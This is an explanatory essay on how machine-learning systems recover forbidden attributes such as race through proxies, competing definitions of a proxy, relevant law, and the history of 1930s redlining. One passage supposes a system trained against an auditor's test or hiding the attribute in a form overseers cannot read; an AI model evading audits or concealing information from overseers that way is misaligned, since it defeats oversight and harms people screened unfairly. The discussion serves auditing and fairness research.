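# Detecting the hidden use of forbidden attributes through proxies

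## Forbidden attributes and the data that reveal them

Lenders in the United States may not take an applicant's race into account. The ban appears in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction" and also covers colour, religion, national origin and sex. An obvious way for a lender that scores applicants by computer to comply is to delete the race column before training the scoring system on past loans. Computer scientists call this blindness. It often fails because other features, such as postcodes, surnames and occupations, can carry much of the information that the deleted column held. A permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one is called a proxy, though scholars disagree about exactly when the word applies.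 The same problem arises in hiring, insurance, parole, advertising and medicine, wherever a rule forbids decisions to depend on some fact about a person and a machine learns from other facts about that person.

S denotes the forbidden attribute; in the simplest case S is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. X denotes the permitted inputs, such as income, postcode and repayment history. Y is the target, the outcome the lender wants to predict, such as whether a borrower will default. The system's prediction of Y is written Ŷ, and the lender bases its decision D (whether to approve the loan, and at what interest rate) on Ŷ. Blindness means that X does not include S. Two applicants who differ only in race then get the same Ŷ, whereas a loan officer who has met them both might treat them differently. But applicants of different races tend to differ in the permitted inputs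 as well.

### How training finds the deleted column again

To train a system, the lender gives a learning algorithm a file of past loans, each with its X and the Y that followed. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system to bring Ŷ closer to Y, keeping any pattern in X that improves the match. It does not check what the pattern means or whether using it could be illegal.

Suppose a town has two groups of equal size, and a lender knows only each person's postcode and income, which is the same for everyone. Members of the group S = 1 default on 20% of their loans and everyone else on 10%, whichever postcode they live in. The group S = 1 makes up 90% of postcode A and 10% of postcode B, and the two postcodes are equally large. The default rate is therefore 19% in A and 11% in B, and a system trained without S will learn to predict those rates. A system trained with S would predict 20% for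 the group and 10% for everyone else, so removing S narrows the gap between the two predictions only from ten percentage points to eight.

The general rule behind the example is a standard identity of probability:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) · P(S = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, S = 0) · P(S = 0 | X)

An accurate blind prediction, on the left, is the average of the two predictions an aware system would make for the same X, weighted by the probability that a person with that X belongs to each group. The blind system need not compute those weights separately, but if it predicts well, its output will match this average. If people with the same X default at the same rate in both groups, the weights make no difference and S drops out.

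*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022), a critique of US fair lending law, makes the legal version of this point. Banning a protected characteristic as an input matters only when the characteristic is predictive, which is also when training is liable to recover it from other inputs. How serious this problem is depends on why S predicts Y. Race may predict default only because it correlates with things the lender cannot observe, such as wealth or access to credit. With better data on these, race would no longer improve the prediction. Age, or income from public assistance, may be more directly related to a borrower's future income, in which case richer data would make it easier to recover the characteristic accurately. Gillis expects that the difference between a blind and an aware system could eventually disappear for such characteristics.

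### Redundant encoding

The more traces of S that X contains, the easier S is to recover. Redundant encoding means that several features carry the same information about S. If the postcode is removed, for example, the surname and shopping history still indicate S. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) listed redundant encoding in a "catalog of evils" as a way to defeat blindness, and Hardt and colleagues (2016) rejected blindness for the same reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The 2011 paper gave the example of Facebook, where deleting the fields for a user's sex and romantic interests would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had inferred men's sexual preferences from those of their male friends. Dwork and colleagues added that an encoding can do harm even if no one knows it exists.

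*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard deep learning models can learn to predict a patient's race from medical scans in which human experts see no obvious sign of it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a general-purpose X-ray model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays balanced by sex, age and race. The model's internal representation revealed more about the patients' demographics than the radiologists could read from the same images, although its developers had not trained it to identify demographics. Disease does not seem to account for all of the signal. In work on *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a toolkit for finding such traces, sex and race were still detectable among patients with matching diagnoses, though the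 detection methods agreed only moderately.

Mutual information, written I(X; S), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about S, in bits. In the invented town, learning someone's group removes one bit of uncertainty about it, and learning their postcode removes 0.53 bits. Researchers more often train a second model to predict S from X and report its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. Postcode in the invented town would give 0.90.

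Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured this for eight pairings of a well-known research dataset with a sensitive attribute. Gillis had already measured it for two attributes in Boston-area mortgage applications, which are the two mortgage rows below.

| Data | Forbidden attribute S | AUC for predicting S from the other data |
|---|---|---|
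| Chest X-rays (NIH) | Gender | 0.998 |
| Income records (Adult) | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Violent crime rates (Crime) | Race | 0.98 |
| Income records (Adult) | Gender | 0.93 |
| Boston mortgage applications | Marital status | 0.90 |
| Images of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin type | 0.89 |
| Boston mortgage applications | Age (above or below median) | 0.84 |
| Credit risk (German) | Age | 0.79 |
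| Reoffending (Compas) | Race | 0.69 |
| Employment (Folktables) | Race | 0.68 |

How accurately S can be recovered varies widely. The Compas and Folktables data, for example, give only a rough idea of a person's race. But Gillis treats the mortgage figures as a lower bound, because the Boston data consist mainly of traditional underwriting variables and online lenders have many more variables.

Ceccon and colleagues also trained blind systems, which never saw S, on data in which they had flipped favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group only. With the chest X-rays, where the images almost always reveal gender, they measured the share of real disease cases that the system detected. The gap between men and women was 0.01 with no labels flipped, 0.09 with a fifth of the women's positive labels flipped, and 0.48 with all of them flipped. In the Compas data, the gap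 between white and Black defendants barely changed (0.17 before, 0.15 after flipping every label), because the system predicted unfavourable outcomes more often for both groups. A blind system can reproduce a prejudice against one group only to the extent that X distinguishes the groups. When the researchers removed the features most correlated with S, one after another, the corrupted labels did less damage.

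Deleting the proxies along with S can also remove information needed for a sound decision. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whom *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes, explained that criteria relevant to such a decision often also happen to reveal group membership. A bank that discards every feature correlated with race may have little left to predict default with. Checking features one at a time doesn't help much either, because several that seem harmless individually can reveal S in combination.

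### When blindness recovers only part of S

A blind system that recovers S imperfectly makes a second kind of mistake. In the invented town, it predicts 11% for members of the riskier group who live in postcode B, whose true rate is 20%, and 19% for members of the safer group who live in postcode A, whose true rate is 10%. Its average prediction is 18.2% for the riskier group instead of 20%, and 11.8% for the safer group instead of 10%.

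Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied a large US online lender whose system uses neither race nor gender. They compared the lender's profit on 79,251 personal loans from 2019, reasoning that accurately priced loans should be about equally profitable across groups. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers; loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the lender's inputs, without race or gender. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's, which suggests that leaving out race and gender had in effect given Black borrowers and men a discount.

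Adding race and gender to the model hardly changed its overall accuracy (its AUC for default rose from 0.665 to 0.667), but it aligned predictions with actual defaults in every group. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black borrowers by three percentage points, and US law forbids using these attributes. Coots and colleagues consider the cause of the errors hard to determine. Their race labels are estimates based on names and addresses, because lenders are not allowed to collect data on race for loans of this type.

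Auditors often face obstacles like the missing risk score. An auditor with black-box access can choose a system's inputs but see only its outputs. They might submit two applications that differ only in postcode and compare the interest rates. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the system's internals, such as the weight it puts on postcode. Coots and colleagues had neither kind of access to the risk model itself, and worked from its inputs along with the loan terms and repayments.

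### Accident, concealment and adaptation

The systems described so far could all produce their results without anyone intending them. They are ordinary learners that pick up correlations with S because these help to predict Y. Unintentional discrimination by proxy is common and well documented, and *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes it as probably more frequent than the deliberate kind.

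A provider that conceals what it knows presents a different problem. An employer who wants to turn away applicants of one ethnicity can reject them by postal code and point out that the rule never mentions ethnicity, a practice lawyers call masking. Since the amendments in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), whether a neutral-looking lending criterion is unlawful under that act depends on this kind of intent. A provider can also create misleading evidence. Dwork and colleagues imagined a bank that rejects one plainly excellent applicant from outside the protected group so that it can cite the case if accused of discrimination. The software behind such a scheme may be just a list of postal codes, but the scheme is hard to catch because the people running it choose what the overseer sees.

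A system is adaptive when the test meant to catch its use of S has shaped its behaviour, either because developers trained it against the test or because it can reason about the test. This can happen without ill will. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the online lender Upstart, proposes a test that flags a feature when some range of its values points strongly to one group. An "adjuster" then learns to alter the flagged feature until the test's statistic falls. The adjuster relies on the remaining features, which together can still reveal group membership; the aim is that no single feature should concentrate that information. Sharma is open about this, and has the respectable purpose of keeping useful information that lenders would otherwise throw away. Still, once something has been trained on the test, a pass is no longer much evidence about forms of S that the test does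 not measure.

A system might go further and encode S in a form the overseer cannot read, much as a spy hides a message in an ordinary letter. The plentiful evidence on ordinary learners does not show whether systems do this outside experiments, or how well.

### Three questions for an overseer

An overseer of any kind of system can ask whether the inputs reveal S, whether the system uses what they reveal, and whether outcomes differ by S. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of competing definitions, calls the corresponding relationships capacity, proxy use and bottom line impact. Checking the inputs requires a sample of records with S attached, but no access to the system. Checking for use requires running the system or inspecting its internals. A gap in outcomes can be found from the decisions and S alone, but finding it does not show its cause.

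Data can reveal an attribute that a model seems hardly to use. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) studied 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. The models' representations of the images revealed sex with an AUC of 0.94 and race with an AUC of 0.83. Removing race from the representations lowered the AUC for detecting disease by only 0.0015, and removing sex lowered it by even less. Removing heart failure, which was harder to detect from the images than race or sex, lowered it by 0.018. The models therefore seemed hardly to use race, even though the gaps in performance between racial groups averaged 0.069. However, the method removes only what a linear formula can pick up, so a model that used race in a more complicated way could have produced the same small drop.

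## What makes one trait a proxy for another

Even if a test shows that ZIP codes (US postcodes) reveal race and that a lender's system uses them, the system might be using them for what they indicate about local incomes and picking up race by accident. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson separates two difficulties. The practical one is that a learning algorithm denied one revealing feature will find another. But fixing that first requires knowing what makes any of these features a proxy, which Johnson calls the hard proxy problem. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the law professor Deborah Hellman sorts the existing answers into statistical, historical and intentional ones. These answers clearly differ on four of Hellman's cases, in which Z denotes the candidate proxy.

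- The law bars an insurer from using genetic information. Its system charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Z is membership.
- A bank trains its system without race. The system predicts repayment from ZIP code, and the bank ends up turning away a disproportionate share of Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman calls this unintentional redlining, after the older practice of refusing to serve Black neighbourhoods.
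- A hiring system marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Z is attendance.
- A college that may not consider race favours applicants who would be the first graduates in their families, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Z is first-generation status.

### Prediction through the group

The simplest statistical account counts any feature that correlates with S as a proxy for it. Nearly every interesting fact about a person correlates at least weakly with race, so nearly everything would qualify. Requiring a strong correlation does not solve the problem. In Tschantz's example, the result of a genetic test for the variant behind sickle cell anaemia correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is hardly using it in place of race. The strength of a correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool that its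 maker sells everywhere but that is most popular in Atlanta, and a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask instead why the feature is useful. Under their definition, a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group is proxy discrimination when its usefulness "derives, at least in part, from the very fact" that it does so. Membership of the Facebook group helps to predict insurance claims because members are likelier to carry the gene. An auditor can check this by adding S to the model and seeing whether Z still helps. Z works entirely through S when

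P(Y = 1 | Z, S) = P(Y = 1 | S)

and S still improves the prediction among people with the same Z.

The check also helps identify which forbidden attribute a trait is a proxy for. In Prince and Schwarcz's original example, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Charging its members more would probably hurt African Americans disproportionately. But membership would be just as predictive in a model that included every applicant's race, provided that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial gap in life expectancy. So membership is a proxy for genetic risk rather than race, and the racial disparity is a side effect.

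The invented town of the previous section contains a perfect proxy in this sense. Members of each group default at the same rate in both postcodes, so postcode predicts nothing once the lender knows the group. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that Z predict Y *only* through S, and uses real ZIP codes as a counterexample. ZIP codes also track wealth and income, which affect repayment whatever the borrower's race, so ZIP code would still predict default in a model that included race. On that reading, ZIP code is not a proxy for race, even in a case that looks like redlining.

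The original wording, "at least in part", is looser than the strict test. Suppose that living in postcode A now adds four percentage points to everyone's risk. The riskier group defaults at 22% in A and 18% in B, and everyone else at 12% and 8%. A blind system will predict 21% for A and 9% for B. Eight points of that gap come from the uneven spread of the two groups across the postcodes, and four from the postcodes themselves. Postcode fails the strict test, although two thirds of its predictive power comes through the group. The looser wording counts it as a proxy, but would also count a feature that owed very little of its usefulness to S.

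Prince and Schwarcz narrow the definition further, arguing that unintentional proxy discrimination arises where S carries predictive information that permitted data cannot capture more directly. If good records of wealth and income make race redundant, as Gillis suggested they might, ZIP code cannot improve the prediction by standing in for race. Whether ZIP code is a proxy therefore depends partly on what other data the bank has.

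The US Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma describes it, is the strict one. Sharma objects that it defines a proxy relative to a single prediction task, so an auditor needs the outcomes Y and could reach different answers about the same feature for different tasks. One of Tschantz's examples suggests that the definition should stay tied to the task. In a gym with sex-segregated locker rooms, the room that people use reveals their sex. But if the gym uses the room to predict which exit they want to be picked up at, it would be odd to suspect discrimination by sex, because the prediction depends on where the room is.

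A detector built on this account therefore needs Z, S and Y for the same people. One method is to train one model with S and another without it, then check whether the weight on Z is lower in the model with S. Tschantz warns that this can mislead. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, splits the weight equally between two features that are equally useful copies of each other, but puts all of it on one if the other is missing. Either feature can then look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor starts with.

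### A history of discrimination

The sickle cell variant correlates with race because of ancestry, while ZIP code correlates with race in American cities in large part because of segregation. Hellman earlier proposed that Z is a proxy for S when the two correlate and a history of discrimination or injustice explains why. By this definition, ZIP code is a proxy for race, however well it also predicts income, but the sickle cell test is not.

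On Johnson's account, whether Z is a proxy depends on why a decision-maker's use of Z picks out the people it does. If the explanation goes back to acts of discrimination against a group, Z is a proxy for membership of that group. This holds even if the two no longer correlate, and Johnson calls the usual focus on correlation a "red herring".

The Facebook group for people with a genetic disease is a counterexample to both versions of the historical account. People with the disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them, so neither version counts membership as a proxy. The historical accounts also count very ordinary traits as proxies. Income is about the most ordinary input to a credit decision, but these accounts make it a proxy for race because past discrimination helps to explain racial differences in income.

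A statistical test alone cannot apply these accounts, because two datasets with identical numbers can have different histories. An auditor would also need historical evidence, such as old maps, statutes and lending policies. On Johnson's account, Z might be a proxy for S even if a test found no relationship between them.

### A purpose of selecting by the group

Under US constitutional law, whether a neutral law discriminates depends on its purpose. Massachusetts once gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted the preference "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Hellman restates the ruling as a theory of proxies: veteran status is a proxy for sex only if the legislature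 chose it because it correlates with sex.

This fits the original redlining, which Prince and Schwarcz describe as a covert way for firms to achieve discriminatory aims. Under it, decision-makers whose rules only happen to correlate with S are not using proxies. But the Facebook group, the ZIP codes and the women's colleges don't count as proxies either, because nobody selected those features to reach S.

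The college that prefers first-generation students does have such a purpose, and US law is unclear about whether purpose is enough to make a neutral criterion illegal. In a July 2025 memorandum, Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" are illegal if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by those characteristics. The memorandum also covers criteria "selected because they correlate with" those characteristics, in a passage quoted in Cooley's *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients* (2025). Its examples include asking applicants to show "lived experience" and recruiting in particular places. The memorandum gives the Attorney General's view of existing law and, as ArentFox Schiff's *The AG's July 29, 2025, Guidance on Discrimination*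 points out, announces no new legal requirements. Culver's *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny* (2025), written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group opposed to racial preferences, likewise describes some schools' and government bodies' use of ZIP code and income as discrimination by proxy.

An investigator who follows *Feeney* examines who chose Z, what they knew and what they wrote to each other. Correlation can also be evidence of their intent. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of a bank that may not consider marital status but whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank notices that a changed surname and the number of joint accounts correlate with divorce. It may use these facts as long as it does not intend to turn away divorced people. However, the article questions how anyone can claim innocence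 when a variable conspicuously tracks a forbidden attribute (race, in its main example) and does little for a lawful goal.

The table applies the three accounts and Hellman's current view to the four cases. Several verdicts are conditional because the cases leave some facts open.

| Is Z a proxy for S? | Statistical | Historical | Intentional | Hellman's present view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group, for genetic risk | Yes | No | No | No verdict |
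| ZIP code, for race | Not if it must predict only through race; yes if "in part" is enough and race adds something | Yes | No | Plausibly, but a close case |
| Women's college, for sex | Yes, if it predicts less once the model knows sex | Probably, since women's colleges arose when others excluded women | No | Yes |
| First-generation status, for race | Yes, if the college values it for its link with race | Plausibly, through unequal schooling | The purpose is there; the law is unclear on whether that is enough | No |

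### Several relations under one word

Tschantz responds to such disagreements by dividing the meaning of "proxy" into separate relations. Besides capacity, proxy use and bottom line impact, Tschantz asks whether the system leaves S unused, and then how these relations cause one another. The use of Z is *consequential* if it causes the gap in outcomes. An auditor can test this by removing Z from a finished model's inputs and seeing whether the gap shrinks. Use is *capacity-induced* if the system uses Z because Z reveals S, which is how Tschantz interprets Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Z is *substituting* for S if the system uses Z because it cannot use S.

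Substitution and capacity-induced use often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An algorithm that takes every helpful feature available may use ZIP code because it reveals race, and would do so even if race were in the data, so ZIP code is not a substitute. Conversely, suppose S and Z are unrelated, either would predict Y well enough, and Z costs more to collect. A system barred from using S will switch to Z, even though Z reveals nothing about S.

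Tschantz doubts that any set of these relations is both necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better as more of the relations hold and as they hold more strongly. A project to define and eliminate proxy discrimination precisely would have to either adopt an artificially narrow definition or disallow almost all classification. Auditors therefore have good reason to report each relation separately. However, the relations don't cover how Z came to track S, so the report would omit what someone who shares Johnson's view considers the decisive fact.

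### "Proxy" as a verdict

Hellman now thinks that all three families describe real uses of the word and that nothing in the word itself can settle which is correct. People who ask whether Z is a proxy want to know whether to treat a decision based on Z as if it were based on S. If the answer is yes, whoever made the decision has a much heavier burden of justification, though the decision is not necessarily wrong. Even some mathematical definitions contain a judgement of this sort. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* presents one in which a proxy is a variable that lies downstream of S in a causal diagram, correlates with S and "should not affect the prediction". Its example is a person's name as a proxy for gender.

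What counts as a proxy depends on the practice. If Sarah signs a form letting Paul cast her vote at a club meeting, Paul is her proxy whether or not their opinions correlate. If the club president could choose Sarah's proxy for her, that person might still be called a proxy under the rules, but the arrangement would defeat the point of voting, which is to let Sarah exercise her own choice. Hellman argues that in discrimination, the answer depends on what it means to treat someone worse "because of" S, and on why the law protects S.

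Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination depends on the reasons people take themselves to have or on what causes their judgments. In one example, Jack sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates Jamal, who is Black, below Jane, who is white. If discrimination depends on the reasons Jack takes himself to have, he has not discriminated by race. On that view, only the intentional account of proxies fits, and learned systems will hardly ever use proxies. If discrimination depends on causes, Jack has discriminated, and all three accounts remain possible.

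Hellman favours an account based on causes and holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently by them is especially likely to demean. On this view, excluding graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as excluding women, so attendance is a proxy for sex. ZIP code is a harder case, and its racial meaning comes from the public memory of redlining. First-generation status is not a proxy for race, whatever the college's purpose, because preferring first-generation students does not express what a racial preference would.

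These premises are open to dispute. Johnson thinks we can find the correct descriptive account by using moral unease about a case as a guide to which features are meaningfully about a group. Hellman replies that such unease may already reflect an answer to the normative question. That seems right, but Hellman's own view still requires descriptive work. On the causes view, a feature with no causal connection to S cannot be a proxy, so somebody has to establish the connection.

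Scholars also disagree about how the law should classify proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz treat it as a kind of disparate impact, which is easier to justify than disparate treatment. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether EU law might treat some algorithmic decisions as direct discrimination, which generally allows no such justification. Aarhus University's *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* summarises an argument by Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen that prominent algorithmic cases are neither direct nor indirect discrimination and form a third category.

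A learned system may recover race from a combination of hundreds of features that has no name and no public meaning. It is hard to see how using such a combination could demean anyone, so under Hellman's account of why the law protects S, it would apparently not count as a proxy, however exactly it tracked race. Some might accept that result. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose work Tschantz discusses, hesitated to condemn proxy discrimination too covert to reinforce hostile attitudes. But Prince and Schwarcz see other purposes for the bans, including sharing risk across society and reversing the effects of past discrimination. An insurer that charges carriers of a gene more defeats risk-sharing just as thoroughly if nobody can interpret the combination of features that identified them.

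### Whether race is separate from its proxies

All of this assumes that Z and S are distinct. The philosopher Lily Hu, whom Hellman quotes, disputes that for race. Hu holds that some of the correlates of being Black that machine learning uncovers are among the social facts that define the category. A system that sorts people by those facts may be sorting by race itself.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* supports a similar view with legal history. Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant, applied for US citizenship when the law reserved naturalisation for white people and people of African birth or descent. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" and born in Amritsar was white, and the Court ruled that he was not. Judges thus used caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide a man's race, and the article argues that it is paradoxical to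 "purge" a data file of race while treating such features as mere correlates. It also finds later courts inconsistent, because they have called location and ancestry proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles strongly associated with race.

The objection is most damaging to the statistical check, which compares people of the same race who live in different ZIP codes. If where people live is part of what race is socially, this comparison does not hold race fixed. An auditor can still make the comparison using a recorded label, such as the race people report on a form, but the result is then about the label.

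Hellman thinks the dispute often makes no practical difference. When an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court can treat the refusal as disability discrimination without deciding whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it. Hellman concedes that this won't settle every case, because a feature might be part of race on Hu's view but not be a proxy for it on someone else's.

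### Purpose in a system without motives

A machine learning system, in Hellman's words, "is not motivated at all". Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* concludes that the law's intent tests are "essentially useless" against algorithms. Swisher cites the case of Derek Mobley. Employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs, and a court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Swisher would presume discrimination whenever the mutual information between a system's classifications and S exceeds a legal threshold. This avoids the question of purpose, but it has the same problem as simple correlation, because an accurate test for sickle cell anaemia would also carry information about race.

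Even if a system has no purposes, the people who build or use it can. A developer who tells a system to find features that exclude a group has the purpose that *Feeney* requires. It is harder to say whether someone who only knows about a proxy's effect has that purpose. Suppose an auditor shows a bank that ZIP code improves its model mainly by revealing race, and the bank keeps using ZIP code for the profit. Under *Feeney*, the bank may be acting only in spite of the racial effect, and so without the required purpose. But Alexander and Cole saw almost no moral difference between a school that keeps a neutral rule after learning why it works and a school that adopted the rule for that reason. They were also uneasy about a doctrine that rewards ignorance.

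Swisher's claim that an AI system is incapable of intent is more contestable. Tschantz sees no philosophical bar to ascribing intentions to non-living things, and Hellman leaves open whether some of a system's processes are enough like acting for a reason. A system's behaviour offers some evidence of intent, though much of it is ambiguous. If a system stops using ZIP code after developers retrain it on data in which ZIP code is no longer correlated with race, it probably used ZIP code because of that correlation. But an ordinary learning algorithm would also stop if the correlation was what made ZIP code predictive. If developers delete ZIP code and the system finds a replacement, that is no better evidence of intent, because optimizing for accuracy would have the same result.

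Stronger evidence would be a system that kept sorting people by S even when this made its predictions worse, as measured against its own training data. A system trained on a prejudiced manager's ratings, by contrast, can copy the prejudice and still predict the ratings well. Tschantz observes that it takes a nonstandard algorithm to make a model rely on a proxy that doesn't help to predict Y. Something besides accuracy must then have shaped the system, but we could not tell from its behaviour alone whether that was a person's instruction or an objective the system had picked up in training.

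## How redlining worked and how it was proved

Redlining takes its name from the red shading on old maps of lending risk. Investigators can more easily establish why American mortgage programmes of the 1930s avoided certain neighbourhoods because officials in the most important one wrote down its reasons. After open racial rules became illegal, investigators had to find other kinds of proof.

Two federal agencies drew such maps. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought mortgages that borrowers were struggling to repay and refinanced them on easier terms. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded a year later, insured private lenders against default rather than lending money itself. In return, lenders had to offer lower interest rates, smaller down payments and longer terms. By 1940 the FHA insured 13% of outstanding mortgage debt on small residential buildings.

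### How the FHA graded a location

Under the Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1938), valuators scored each property's location out of 100 across eight features. "Relative economic stability" was worth up to 40 points and "protection from adverse influences" up to 20. The other six, such as transport and taxes, shared the remaining 40. The valuator rated each feature from 1 to 5 or marked it "Reject". A single "Reject" meant recommending against insurance, whatever the other ratings were.

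Valuators considered race mainly when rating adverse influences. They had to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups are present" nearby and predict whether those groups would move in, because the manual said this generally lowered property values. A ravine, a park or a fast road could improve the rating by keeping such groups out. The Federal Housing Administration (1936) had already listed "inharmonious racial groups" among the things such barriers kept away. The 1938 manual also called for lower ratings where local children had to attend school with many pupils from "an incompatible racial element". For new subdivisions, it recommended deed restrictions that barred occupation "except by the race for which they are intended".

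Under the FHA's 1938 manual, a single "Reject" could decide a case, and valuators were told not to hesitate to reject locations with little protection from adverse influences. Edward Pinto, a sceptic about the FHA's role, has pointed out that the manual discussed race on only one and a quarter of its more than 500 pages, but page counts are a poor guide to a rule's weight when one rating can decide the outcome.

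The FHA also had detailed data. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) describes federal instructions from July 1935 for mapping cities by "rent and race". Mappers marked every block where at least 10% of households were not white, and joined four or more adjoining marked blocks into a "non-white economic area". They grouped the remaining blocks by average rent. Where no block data existed, the FHA's chief housing economist, Homer Hoyt, recommended average rent as the best proxy for a neighbourhood's quality.

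### The better-known maps

HOLC's maps are more famous, largely because they survived. They covered more than 200 cities and graded neighbourhoods from least to most risky as A (green), B (blue), C (yellow) or D (red). For decades many historians assumed that these maps had guided both agencies and private lenders. This assumption was hard to check because the FHA had destroyed its records of where it insured loans.

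*New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using county land records, which list every mortgage regardless of what a federal agency does with its own files. The researchers collected records of every loan HOLC made in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, and nearly all those the FHA insured there from 1935 to early 1940, over 16,000 loans in total. They placed each loan on the HOLC map and looked up the borrower's race in the census.

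| City | Homeowners living in areas HOLC graded D | HOLC loans in those areas | FHA-insured loans in those areas | FHA-insured loans found to Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 25 |
| Peoria | 29.8% | 19.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Greensboro | 18.6% | 17.1% | 1.2% | 1 |

HOLC lent widely in areas that it later coloured red. Black borrowers held about 10% of its Baltimore loans, although only 4% of the city's homeowners were Black, and in the other two cities their share of loans was close to their share of homeowners. The FHA insured very few mortgages in those areas. The researchers could match only 66% to 78% of FHA borrowers to the census, so they may have missed a few Black borrowers, but not enough to change the overall result.

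The dates also count against the old account. HOLC had made about 90% of its loans before it began mapping in 1935, and it finished the maps of these three cities in 1937 and 1938. The FHA avoided the areas HOLC would later mark red from the start, and its lending pattern barely changed once the maps existed. In the National Archives, the researchers found an FHA map of Greensboro with an unexplained red pencil line across it. Nearly every FHA-insured loan in the city was on one side of the line.

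These figures don't show by themselves that race was the reason. The FHA favoured new and expensive houses, and its typical borrower had a higher income than about three quarters of the city's homeowners, so poor, old neighbourhoods would have done badly even under a rule that ignored race. Morgan Park, a prosperous Baltimore suburb built for Black residents, was an exception, and 11 of its 26 Black homeowners had FHA loans. A stream separated it from most of its white neighbours, its streets did not connect with the adjoining district, and its deeds barred white occupants. It met the manual's requirements almost perfectly, which suggests that valuators were applying the rules on racial stability as written.

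The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) attributes the contrast between the agencies to their legal mandates. HOLC had to rescue existing loans, wherever they were. The FHA could insure only "economically sound" loans, which it interpreted as excluding core urban neighbourhoods and places whose racial make-up might change.

### What put Black neighbourhoods in the red zones

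Fishback and colleagues asked whether HOLC's mapmakers had marked neighbourhoods down for being Black or for being poor, a separate question from whether the maps directed HOLC's lending. In the nine large northern cities they examined, over 95% of Black homeowners lived in D zones, but 92% of the homeowners in those zones were white.

They first predicted each small district's chance of a D from facts other than the race of its Black and white residents, including rents, house prices, occupations and the share of foreign-born people. If mapmakers had marked fairly prosperous Black districts down to a D, Black districts with that grade should have looked better off than white ones, but they looked worse off. This comparison is weaker than it seems because it relies on averages. Mapmakers could have applied a harsher standard to Black districts, and the average for those graded D would still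 be low if most of them were poor enough to fail either standard.

The researchers therefore also looked at the borders between C and D zones, where a small change in the line would have changed a household's grade. In 1930, years before the maps were drawn, house prices were already about 9% lower on the D side, and the Black share of residents was about five percentage points higher. Black households also clustered just inside the D zones, as if mapmakers had moved some borders to include them. The researchers estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D zones. The 20% figure assumes that every border should have run 100 metres further into the D zone. Reassigning only the households in the cluster gives a much smaller figure.

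This estimate covers only bias in the mapmaking. As the researchers stress, discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing had helped make these districts poor, so rents and house prices already reflected its effects. Someone who accepts the historical account of proxies from the previous section could agree with every number and still call the grades a proxy for race.

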